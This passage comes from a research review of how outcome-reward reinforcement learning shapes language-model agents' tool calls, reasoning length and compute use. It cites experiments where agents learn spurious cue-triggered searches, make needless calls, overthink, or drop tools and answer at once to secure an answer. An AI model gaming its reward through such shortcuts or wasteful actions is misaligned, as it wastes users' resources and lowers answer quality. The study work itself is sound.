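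A third influence is that standard algorithms produce very few rollouts without a tool call, as Chen and colleagues found. If every rollout in a group calls a tool, the group contains no evidence about whether the question needed one and no direct answer to reinforce. Chen and colleagues therefore make at least two of every sixteen rollouts tool-free by forbidding tools in the prompt and disabling them. These rollouts provide the missing evidence, but a pure outcome reward would still not favour the tool-free answers.

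### How the algorithm treats long rollouts

Tool calls make a rollout longer, and some training algorithms treat long and short rollouts differently by accident. The original GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong rollouts of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 0.01 in the short one and 0.001 in the long one. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that this favours long wrong answers over short ones. Among right answers, the same arithmetic favours short ones. They found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the formula for PPO, an older algorithm, doesn't include it.

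Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They trained a small model with each version on competition mathematics, using an outcome reward. Responses grew longer under both versions as the reward rose. Under the original GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, and wrong answers ended up much longer than under Dr. GRPO. So some of the growth that other researchers had taken for deeper reasoning was probably a side effect of the formula.

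Dividing by the standard deviation can also cause problems on easy questions. If seven of eight rollouts are right, the failure gets an advantage of about −2.6 and each success about +0.4. If the failure is the only rollout that answered from memory, the update strongly discourages answering from memory on a question that the model nearly always gets right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the general pattern for large groups. At a success rate of $p$, GRPO gives a small improvement a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so an improvement at 95% counts 2.3 times as much as an equal one at 50%, while Dr. GRPO counts them equally.

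Later studies mostly confirm the length bias for wrong answers but disagree about its importance. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong responses than from right ones alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers were longer than right ones when a small model was trained with the original GRPO. But Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the effects of right and wrong answers largely balance each other in GRPO.

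The researchers compared GRPO with GSPO, a variant that also divides by length, and changed nothing else. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. They attribute the shortening to GSPO discarding more of the signal from wrong answers, so that the signal from right answers, which favours brevity, dominates. The effect also depended on the questions, as GSPO shortened responses on one set but lengthened them when the researchers added harder mathematics.

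Those studies measured text without tool calls. For agents, removing the division by length can discourage tool use. DAPO averages over all tokens together, so longer wrong rollouts receive a larger total penalty. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* found that agents tend to call a tool again after a call fails, and that wrong rollouts contain more of these retries. Training penalizes the retries for the wrong answer even if they ran correctly. In 73.6% of training batches, the net credit for tool calls was positive when each rollout had equal weight but negative when averaged over tokens.

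### Calling a tool for the wrong reason

Training also affects which questions prompt an agent to call a tool. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would learn to call a tool in response to an irrelevant feature of the prompt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and an outcome reward on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. In each run, they added one cue to every question of one type. They then gave the agent questions of the other type, with and without the cue, and compared how often it called the unsuitable tool.

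Three of the six cues suggested searching: a label that looked like an entry in a web index, the tag "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, which is common in prompts for search agents. The other three suggested programming: the header of a notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and the tag "code".

The search cues worked. The table shows how often agents that had seen them on factual questions searched the web when solving mathematics problems.

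| Cue | Harder problems, without cue | Harder problems, with cue | School arithmetic, without cue | School arithmetic, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Answer tags | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| "Reference" tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

The cues changed the behavior of an agent trained without them by at most 1.8 percentage points. Accuracy did not reliably reveal the problem. With the web index label, the agent trained with cues searched on school arithmetic at a rate of 40.1%, but its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label. The answer tags lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6% on the same problems.

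The programming cues had no comparable effect. They changed the rate of Python calls on factual questions by at most about five points, and agents trained without cues showed changes just as large.

To explain the difference, Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts form only for a tool that the agent has learned to use well. The agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The GRPO update may explain why shortcuts depend on this learning. If searching separated right rollouts from wrong ones, the updates would have reinforced it strongly, and the cue was in the prompt each time. Python probably received less consistent credit, so the agent would have formed only a weak habit for a cue to trigger.

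The cue also had to suit the tool. When the researchers added the programming cues to factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. Search cues on mathematics problems produced no shortcut either.

The explanation is plausible, but search was the only tool the agent learned to use well. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of competence from other differences between searching and programming. Each condition was also a single run of 30 steps. With the answer tags, the shortcut appeared when at least 80% of the cued training examples were factual questions, but did not appear at 70%. More runs might show a more gradual threshold. Even so, a developer could create such a cue by accident, for instance by taking all the factual questions from a source with distinctive formatting.

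### Pressures against using tools

Other parts of the training setup often implicitly penalize tool calls. The most obvious is a limit on turns or text. If an agent that runs out of either gets a reward of zero, it loses the whole reward when a call uses up its last turn. Kim and colleagues note that counting such rollouts as failures can bias training against tools, so they exclude these rollouts from the calculation. Liu, Yin and colleagues deduct up to 0.3 as a response approaches the maximum length. Their models had no tools, but the same rule would penalize an agent for calls late in a long rollout.

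A penalty for formatting errors can also discourage extra tool calls. Chen and colleagues give a rollout a reward of −1 if its format is wrong, regardless of the answer. Suppose one tool call in fifty is malformed. An extra call then gives an otherwise correct rollout a 2% chance of dropping from 1 to −1. This lowers its expected reward by 0.04, the same as the explicit penalty per search in the earlier worked example.

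Some forms of reinforcement learning also discount rewards that arrive later. At a discount of 2% per step, a right answer after twenty steps earns about 67% of the full reward, which favours shorter rollouts. The version of GRPO described above has no such discount.

Many developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The training objective becomes

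$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each rollout a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Two correct rollouts receive the same reward, so their relative frequencies stay the same as in the reference model. If the reference model answered correctly with five searches twice as often as with one, the ideal trained model will do so too. The penalty for departing from the reference model therefore discourages new needless actions but preserves any that the model learned in earlier fine-tuning.

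Liu, Chen and colleagues explain why developers can leave the penalty out. In earlier work, the penalty kept the model's output close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model was accurate. A rule-based verifier doesn't become less accurate when the output moves away from that text. Leaving the penalty out also saves memory and computation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained their agents without it, so nothing kept those agents close to their original behavior.

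### When tool use collapses

In several experiments, agents almost stopped using their tools. Kim and colleagues started with a vision model that other researchers had trained to zoom in on parts of an image. They trained it further on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in three-dimensional scenes, rewarding only right answers. Within 80 training steps, the share of rollouts that used the zoom tool fell from about 20% to about 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. Kim and colleagues call this drop in tool use "tool-use collapse".

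The collapse occurred even though they used DAPO's token average instead of the original GRPO's division by length and excluded rollouts that exceeded the turn limit. It also occurred with a larger set of 6,000 questions. They suspect that training favours direct answers because these are shorter and avoid the extra steps of reading and combining several images.

They also trained a model that could never use the tool, and it reached 58.1%. This suggests that the tool contributed little and that abandoning it was mostly sensible. The difference of only 1.1 points is weak support for Kim and colleagues' suggestion that early tool use helped the model learn to reason without the tool.

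Zhao and colleagues describe a similar decline as interaction collapse. With a reward for accuracy alone, their image model's tool calls fell quickly and settled at a low level. To prevent this, they added a bonus of 0.1 for each tool call, which the model received only if its answer was right. The model without the bonus did slightly better early in training but fell behind after about 500 steps. It apparently made fewer calls than would have been best for accuracy, even though its reward did not penalize them.

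The bonus itself encourages needless tool calls. Suppose four rollouts are all correct, three with four calls each and one with none. Their rewards are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.0, so the direct answer falls 0.3 below the mean and the update makes it less likely. Zhao and colleagues recognise this problem and reduce it by training on the groups whose rewards vary most, which usually contain both right and wrong answers.

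Tool use that collapses during training sometimes recovers. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) reports that one method of training a 7-billion-parameter vision model ended in collapse. Under another method, TextCall, tool use collapsed around step 200 but recovered to a rate of 75% by step 800. The paper leaves open whether larger models behave the same way. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that a vision model trained only for accuracy often skipped its tools and guessed from the original image. All of these cases involve models that can already see the image, so they usually have some chance of answering without a tool. An agent that needs a fact it has never learned has much less reason to stop searching.

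The number of successful calls can also fall because a model's calls stop working. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes models that lose the ability to write a valid tool call, after which their performance drops abruptly to almost zero. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* describes a milder case, in which an agent kept trying to use its tools about as often as before, but fewer of the calls ran successfully and its accuracy declined. Kim and colleagues' model, by contrast, became more accurate as it gave up its tool.

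## What experiments show about tool calls

Outcome training can push an agent towards more tool calls or fewer, so only measurement can show which happens in practice. Zeng and colleagues took the most complete measurements. They counted unnecessary calls in trained models, tracked the count during training, and then penalized each call to see what would change.

### Needless calls in finished models

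The average of 0.93 calls per easy problem combines three groups of models. The problems came from GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school arithmetic word problems, and the tool was a Python interpreter. Hard problems are those that a model solved less than half the time without the interpreter.

| Group | Calls per easy problem | Calls per hard problem | Accuracy on easy problems without tools | Accuracy on easy problems with tools |
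|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models trained on outcomes to use tools | 1.42 | 1.57 | 93.2% | 89.9% |
| Six open models | 0.86 | 0.93 | 95.8% | 81.3% |
| Six frontier models | 0.53 | 0.58 | 93.2% | 86.4% |

The ranking fits the idea that outcome rewards encourage overuse, but one model accounts for most of the gap. ReTool-32B made 3.09 calls per easy problem, while the other three outcome-trained models averaged 0.87, nearly the same as the open models. The frontier models also include DeepSeek-R1, which learned mathematics from outcome rewards and made 0.68 calls, so they can't serve as a comparison group without outcome training.

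Problem difficulty hardly affected the number of calls. Each group averaged at most 0.15 more calls on hard problems than on easy ones, although the tool helped far more on the hard ones. Zeng and colleagues also report a test in which every available tool was irrelevant to the question. Leading models still called one about 20% of the time, and open models about 38%.

The number of tool calls depends heavily on the experimental set-up. Qwen3-8B made 0.56 calls per easy problem in this comparison but 2.2 per problem in a later test on all of GSM8K, even though all but 45 of the 1,319 problems were easy for it. It is therefore safer to compare counts within one experiment than between experiments, even when the experiments are in the same paper.

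### How the number changed during training

Zeng and colleagues next fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on examples of tool use, then trained them on mathematics problems with an outcome reward. Each attempt could include up to 16 rounds of tool calls. The researchers tracked the number of calls on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students.

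In this experiment, the 7B model's tool calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8, and the smallest model's calls rose especially fast. Even at 6.8, the 7B model used fewer than half of the available rounds, so the result is evidence against the idea that models use all the rounds they are allowed.

The extra calls may not be overuse, because the model was also getting much better at these problems and the calls might have been the reason. To check, Zeng and colleagues estimated how many calls could be useful. They took each model after fine-tuning but before outcome training and sampled many attempts at every problem (1,024, going by the measure's name, tool@1024). For each problem they recorded the most calls in any correct attempt, and they averaged these maximums over the problems. For example, a problem whose correct attempts contained between one and four calls would contribute a four.

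All the trained models ended up above this ceiling. The ceiling is generous in one way, because the longest successful attempt at a problem probably included unnecessary calls. But it comes from the weaker model before outcome training, and a problem that only the trained model can solve may need more calls than the fine-tuned model ever made in a successful attempt. Exceeding the ceiling is therefore a sign of overuse, though some of the extra calls may have been worthwhile.

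### A charge for each call

The researchers then trained the outcome-trained models further with a different reward. A wrong answer still received −1, but a right answer now received 1 minus 0.05 for every tool call. A right answer with 16 calls would therefore receive 0.2, still far more than a wrong one. Under this reward, if a model is right 80% of the time, another call is worth making if it raises the chance of success by roughly two percentage points.

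The table shows the average number of calls per problem, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | School arithmetic | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 1.5 (60.7%) | 1.4 (10.4%) | 1.5 (2.9%) |
| 7B, outcome reward | 2.2 (92.3%) | 4.5 (40.0%) | 8.6 (23.3%) |
| 7B, outcome reward and charge | 0.3 (92.4%) | 2.3 (35.8%) | 2.5 (24.2%) |
| 32B, original | 1.0 (91.4%) | 1.4 (23.3%) | 1.4 (15.0%) |
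| 32B, outcome reward | 0.5 (94.1%) | 3.2 (56.9%) | 4.1 (54.7%) |
| 32B, outcome reward and charge | 0.1 (94.9%) | 1.5 (59.2%) | 1.7 (53.3%) |

Zeng and colleagues report that the penalty cut tool calls by 66.7% in the 7B model and 60.7% in the 32B model. Average accuracy fell by about one point in the 7B model and rose by slightly less than one point in the 32B model.

This experiment comes closer to a causal test than any other evidence on the question, because the starting model and the training algorithm stayed the same while the reward changed. Finished models differ in their data, their size and much else besides their rewards, and comparing a model before and after training mixes the effect of the reward with everything else the model learned. The researchers also enlarged the groups of rollouts from 16 to 32, which weakens the comparison a little. But in separate runs with groups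 of 8, 16 and 32, apparently without the penalty on tool calls, the 7B model averaged between 4.7 and 5.1 calls, so group size is unlikely to explain a fall to 1.7.

The accuracy figures are imprecise because each year's AIME has only 30 problems. The 7B model's loss of 4.2 points on the 2024 problems amounts to little more than one problem, which could easily be chance. A real loss of a few points could equally have gone undetected.

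Most of the calls that disappeared had evidently contributed very little. The 7B model made over three fewer calls per problem and scored about one point lower. This fits badly with the idea of "rational overuse" for tiny gains. The extra calls could instead have accumulated because the training update credits every action in a successful rollout.

The experiment shows that the reward can control the number of tool calls and that many of the calls were unnecessary. It doesn't show that the lack of a penalty raised the number to 6.8, because a penalty would reduce calls whatever had caused them.

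Chen and colleagues ran a second test of this kind, with search as well as Python. When they removed the penalty for needless calls from their training method, searches per question rose from 1.99 to 3.49 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the answers got slightly worse. Python calls on a mathematics test rose only from 1.03 to 1.06. The effect of not penalizing needless calls may therefore depend a good deal on the tool.

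### Do models misjudge what they can do unaided?

Zeng and colleagues' other explanation for overuse is that models underrate their own knowledge. To test it, they had each model attempt every problem 1,024 times without tools and used the share of right answers to measure how well it could do alone. They then let it attempt each problem eight more times with tools and compared the number of calls with that share. If models judged their abilities well, they should make fewer calls on problems they solve more often alone. The researchers found no consistent relationship. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it nearly always solved without tools, and its accuracy on those problems was lower with tools than without.

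To correct the supposed misjudgement, the researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Both responses in a pair were to the same problem, but the preferred one reached the right answer with at most one tool call, while the other used many. After training, ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by about three points. Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by about one point.

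The gain in accuracy is good evidence that many of ReTool-32B's calls were harmful or at least useless. It is weaker evidence for the misjudgement theory, because the pairs taught the models to prefer short attempts to long ones, and a model could learn that without getting better at judging its own abilities. The reductions were concentrated on problems that the models could solve alone, as the theory would predict, but the training pairs came from easy school arithmetic, which might also explain the pattern. On the harder AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by ten points on the 2024 set and rose by nearly seven on the 2025 set.

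Two later studies examined the models' internal workings. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations just before it began to respond and trained a linear classifier to predict from them whether the model would fail the task without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The models' actual tool use was much less selective. By default, they averaged more than one call per single-step task, with many calls on easy tasks.

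In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in four small models. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten unaided attempts, a fairly strict standard. On arithmetic, the models were wrong about whether to call a calculator on 26.5% to 54% of problems. In most of the errors the researchers traced in two of the models, the classifier correctly identified from the activations whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. When they forced Qwen3-8B to follow the classifier, its wrong choices on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

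These results make simple misjudgement a less convincing explanation, because information about whether a tool was needed was often present but unused. We would expect this if tool calls were largely a habit. But a classifier can pick up cues, such as the length of the numbers in a sum, that the model itself may be unable to use when deciding whether to call a tool. Cheng and colleagues found the signal weaker for factual questions, where the wording reveals less about the difficulty. Neither study compared models trained with and without an outcome reward, so they don't show where such a habit would have come from.

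### Testing the simple theory

In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, 14 of the 16 models were less accurate on easy problems when they had access to Python. On the economic account, an agent trained on outcomes should never use a tool that lowers its accuracy, so this part of the overuse is imperfect optimization.

A small part of the loss probably comes from how the researchers chose the problems. They apparently used the same attempts to classify problems as easy and to measure unaided accuracy, so lucky runs would inflate the measured accuracy. Luck can't explain the losses of 28 and 49 points in the two Llama models, which seem to lack the basic skill of using the interpreter.

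Tool calls may not explain all of the remaining loss. GLM-4.6 made only 0.09 calls per easy problem but lost five points. For calls to account for that loss, more than half of the problems with a call would have had to turn from right to wrong, even if every call had been on a different problem. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) suggests that offering a tool can disrupt a model's answer even when the model never uses it. Its 500 pairs of questions include some that models could answer directly, and the experiment offered a related but unnecessary tool alongside these. With the tool available, the share that six models answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials.

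Models also fail to use helpful tools when calls carry no penalty. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often didn't call a tool on problems they solved less than 20% of the time without one. In Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic test, Llama-3.2-3B skipped a necessary calculator on 39% of all problems and used an unnecessary one on 15%. Qwen3-8B skipped a necessary calculator on only 3.5% and used an unnecessary one on 38.2%, but on factual questions it skipped necessary searches more often than it made unnecessary ones. The lack of a penalty can't explain why an agent would leave a helpful tool unused.

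Outcome training sometimes also reduced tool calls. The 32B model in the table above went from 1.0 call to 0.5 on school arithmetic, while its calls on the AIME problems more than doubled and its accuracy there rose steeply. It learned to use Python according to need, even though training included no penalty for calls.

Chen and colleagues mostly found increases in tool calls. They tested models given only a prompt explaining the tools, and models trained with GRPO or Reinforce++, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The figures are averages over four sets of factual questions and five sets of mathematics problems.

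| Method | 3B: searches | 7B: searches | 3B: Python calls | 7B: Python calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.49 | 2.54 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| GRPO | 2.54 | 2.87 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| Reinforce++ | 2.60 | 2.03 | 1.18 | 1.12 |

Seven of the eight comparisons with prompting show a rise in tool calls. The exception is the 7B model trained with Reinforce++, which searched less than the prompted model and scored four times as high on the factual questions. GRPO's extra 0.84 searches per question came with a score only about two points higher than Reinforce++'s. The rises alone don't show overuse, because the trained models were also much more accurate than the prompted ones. The exception shows that the choice of algorithm can determine whether training increases or decreases tool calls.

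The same reward can also lead to very different amounts of searching. Li and colleagues counted 4.51 searches per question on three sets of factual questions for a 7B model trained with the outcome-only *Search-R1* method. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 1.3 on the same three sets for a *Search-R1* model built on the same 7B model. The details of training and testing evidently affect the number of searches as much as the type of reward does.

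### Searching too much and too little

Zeng and colleagues' training experiments used only models of at most 32 billion parameters, mathematics problems and one tool, a Python interpreter. The models had also been fine-tuned on tool use before outcome training began, which may have created the habit that the later training amplified. Research on search agents removes some of these limits, but with the added difficulty that more of the calls are likely to be necessary, because a model can often work out a sum without Python but can't deduce an obscure fact it never learned.

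*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) found that one search agent could have done without 27.7% of its searches, and that some agents failed to search when they needed to. *HiPRAG* (2025) describes a training method that scores each step for whether the search was necessary. The method reduced the share of needless searches from over 27% in earlier systems to 2.3%, but its lowest under-search rate was 29%, so most of the remaining errors were failures to search when needed.

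Tang and colleagues followed an agent as it learned to search from scratch with an outcome reward. By step 50, it searched in almost every attempt. This was reasonable for most questions, because at step 100 the agent could answer only 12.7% of them without searching. By step 300 it could answer 24.3% without searching, so searching nearly every time had become more wasteful. Eventually, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence to answer, which is a clearer sign of overuse.

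Agents may be rewarded for useless searches partly because the search engine's documents have gaps. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia used in many of these experiments lacked articles the agent needed for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The agent still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once, probably from memory. In 866 cases, some attempts were right and others wrong, so the training update would have reinforced the right attempts, including any searches in them, even though the needed articles were missing.

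But another method in their study produced more searching than outcome rewards did. Agents trained only on outcomes averaged between 1.7 and 2.1 rounds, with a limit of four. With the model Qwen3-8B, they averaged 1.72, compared with 2.99 for agents that were also rewarded for each search that made the right answer more probable. Outcome training also roughly halved the measured overlap between an agent's searches, from 7.9% to 4.2%, which is hard to reconcile with a general drift towards repetition.

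In other runs, searching declined. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) reports an outcome-trained search agent that stopped using its search tool. Between training steps 300 and 400, the share of attempts without a search rose from 0.5% to 100%. The share of right answers fell from 26.0% to 21.8% over the same steps, and later to 19.2%. Only half of the attempts at step 300 produced a final answer, but nearly all did once the searches stopped. The agent may have learned that answering immediately at least guaranteed an answer. Because it got fewer answers right, it failed to maximize its reward, as did the agents that made harmful calls on easy arithmetic, though it used its tool too little rather than too much.

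*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder decline, with two existing search agents making fewer distinct queries as training went on. Since the measure leaves out repeated queries, the total number of searches may have fallen less. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes an agent for much longer searches. Reinforcement learning lowered its average number of calls per correct answer from 28.1 to 24.0 on one difficult browsing test and from 40.0 to 37.1 on another, while accuracy rose. Such an agent has to finish before it reaches its call limit or fills its context window. These limits implicitly penalize extra calls, and the penalty matters far more for an agent that makes thirty calls than for one that makes two.

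### Larger models

Larger models can also overuse tools. Sun, Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B 750 easy tasks, such as naming the capital of France, and it made 1,482 tool calls. Qwen3-1.7B, about one-fortieth the size, made 864. The larger model did respond better to a prompt that described tools as expensive and asked for sparing use. It made about half a call less per easy task, and its accuracy rose slightly. With the same prompt, the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell a lot, especially on hard tasks.

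Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied models that included OpenAI's o4-mini, Kimi-K2 and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. For every correct response, they removed the model's searches one at a time, starting from the last, and had it respond again with the remaining searches. They counted the smallest number of searches that still gave a correct response as the number needed. On average, six models made 0.62 searches per question and needed 0.36, an excess of 70.5%. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest excess, at 84.9%.

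The models made about one needless search for every four questions, though they could have made up to ten searches per question, so the percentage makes the waste sound larger than it was. The method also relies on hindsight, because a search counts as unnecessary if it only confirmed what the model would have guessed correctly without it.

The study also comes close to directly testing for maximal use. The researchers raised o4-mini's search limit in steps from 0 to 19 and measured tokens per correct response, counting each search as 500 tokens and discounting the text that the model read.

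| Search limit | Correct responses | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 9 | 60.8% | 7,490 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

When the limit rose above three searches, the model used more tokens but gave no more correct responses. This is overuse, but well short of the maximum allowed. Raising the limit from 9 to 19 increased token use by only 22%. At the highest limit, the total would cover at most eleven searches per question, even if the model had used no tokens for reading or writing. These token figures may not carry over to other settings, because in the paper's main comparison the same model used only about 1,020 tokens per correct response with a limit of ten.

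Half of the questions in this test, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, had no answer, and models were supposed to say so. Searching helped models with the answerable questions but reduced the share of unanswerable ones that they correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. For most models, the responses that cost the most were attempts to answer unanswerable questions. An outcome reward could encourage such attempts if the training questions all have answers, because admitting ignorance would never earn a reward, while one more search might. However, Xie and colleagues compared finished models, so they couldn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the rest of the training.

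## How much compute agents use when only accuracy counts

Tool calls are only part of the cost of running an agent. The model can also reason at greater length, take more steps or attempt the same task several times, and an outcome reward penalizes none of this. Each of these can make a correct answer more likely, so heavy compute use is not necessarily wasteful.

### What extra compute buys

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and longer working leaves room to try a second method or catch a mistake. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tested how much the extra length helps by training models with several methods of controlling it. In both mathematics and programming, accuracy rose up to an intermediate length and then levelled off or fell. The earlier worked example, in which searches were free but slightly distracting, showed the same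 pattern.

The models' most common answer to each question kept improving with longer reasoning even where single answers had stopped improving, because the individual answers became more scattered. Medium-length reasoning is therefore better for someone who asks once, but longer reasoning may help someone who asks many times and takes the most common answer.

Repeated attempts help most when a test can recognise a right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

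$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the $n$th attempt adds $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ to the chance of success, so each attempt adds less than the one before. The gains usually shrink faster on real tasks, because an agent may have no chance of solving some of them. The table compares two made-up agents that both succeed on 30% of first attempts.

| Attempts | Agent with a 30% chance on every task | Agent with a 60% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest |
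|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 48.7% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The two agents score the same on a single attempt, but increasing the number of attempts from four to eight raises one agent's score by 18 points and the other's by about one point.

When no test is available, the owner can run the agent several times and take the majority answer, which helps only if the agent is usually right. On a question with two possible answers, a majority vote over eleven attempts raises 60% accuracy to 75% but lowers 40% accuracy to 25%. Running the attempts in parallel, or splitting the task among several sub-agents, saves time but not tokens.

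More steps let an agent run its program, read the error message and repair the fault. The cost rises faster than the number of steps, because the model rereads the history each time. If every step adds $k$ tokens, an agent that takes $n$ steps reads

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the reading. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, recorded almost this pattern. They varied the effort setting, with levels such as "low" and "high", that developers now offer for controlling how much a model thinks. On a set of programming tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 14.7 model calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at the highest. The charge for the text it read rose from $0.17 to $0.60, or about 3.5 times, and the total cost from $0.27 to $1.24. These were tasks that the model solved at every setting,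 so the extra dollar bought no additional success.

A long run can still use less compute if it lets a smaller model replace a larger one. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion parameters that Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained on long examples of agents at work, averaging 45,000 tokens each. It outscored two models of about a trillion parameters on five tests, including one of difficult web searches. The laboratory also trained specialist models in six domains and transferred their skills to the small model, so the long examples may not fully explain its scores.

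### Why reasoning grows during training

The best-known case of growing compute use is R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained with rewards for right answers and a tidy format. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) quotes a January 2025 passage in which DeepSeek said the model's thinking time increased steadily, until it was writing hundreds to thousands of tokens. The model also began to reconsider its steps and explore alternative solutions. The reward gave no credit for length, and DeepSeek took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to solve harder problems.

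Liu, Chen and colleagues showed that some of the growth in such runs is a side effect of how the loss function treats long answers. Researchers can judge how much of the rest is useful by looking at questions the model has already mastered, where more reasoning can do little to improve the answers.

*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) made this comparison on questions where all the model's answers were correct. Reinforcement learning still lengthened the responses, on both training and test questions. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning, became more frequent on both easy and hard questions. The paper's explanation is that the model learns to use these words on hard questions and then uses them everywhere, and each one sets off more reasoning. This fits how GRPO works. Groups of all-correct rollouts produce no update, so the model is unlikely to have learned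 the extra length from the easy questions themselves. But fine-tuning on examples also lengthened the answers, so outcome rewards can't be the only cause.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) found the same growth when training a trillion-parameter model. Answers to simple questions that the model got right on the first attempt kept getting longer, which the paper calls "length inertia". The researchers also compared limits of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens per response. The larger limit made responses nearly twice as long on average but raised the reward only marginally.

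This is the closest any of these experiments comes to maximal use, since consumption rose almost in proportion to the allowance. When Xie and colleagues roughly doubled o4-mini's search limit, its token use rose by only 22%. The difference may be that *Ring-Zero* changed the limit during training, when the model's behavior could still adapt to it, whereas o4-mini had finished training.

*Ring-Zero* attributes the growth partly to a loss that, like DAPO's, weights every token equally. But *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and where they are, such a loss should favour shorter answers.

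Responses do not always get longer during training either. In the training runs of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the median response of two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters became shorter. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports both extremes in one set of experiments. Under ordinary GRPO with a plain outcome reward, the model learned to answer without reasoning, and its responses shrank almost to nothing. When the researchers removed the length penalty from the paper's own, more elaborate reward, responses grew until training became unstable.

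### Overthinking

Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping. *Correct, Concise and Complete* measured it by counting how often the right answer appears within a single chain of reasoning. A model that reaches the right answer and then derives it again has probably wasted the later tokens. The paper's training method reduced these repetitions and kept the original model's accuracy at every level of difficulty. The repetitions were more common on hard problems, though, where some may have been useful checks.

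Long reasoning is also a sign that something has gone wrong. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses to each problem and found that longer responses were less often correct, even among those to the same problem. In a second experiment, the researchers cut wrong responses short and had the model complete them. For most of these responses, accuracy had already dropped significantly when the model continued from the first 20% of the text. The model had apparently gone wrong early and then kept writing, so stopping it sooner would often have saved tokens without correcting the answer.

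Agents adjust their compute somewhat to the difficulty of the task. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, found that every agent took longer on harder tasks. The agents whose time increased least also performed worst. Good agents may recognise hard tasks and work longer on them, which is an efficient use of compute rather than overthinking.

### What a higher effort setting changes

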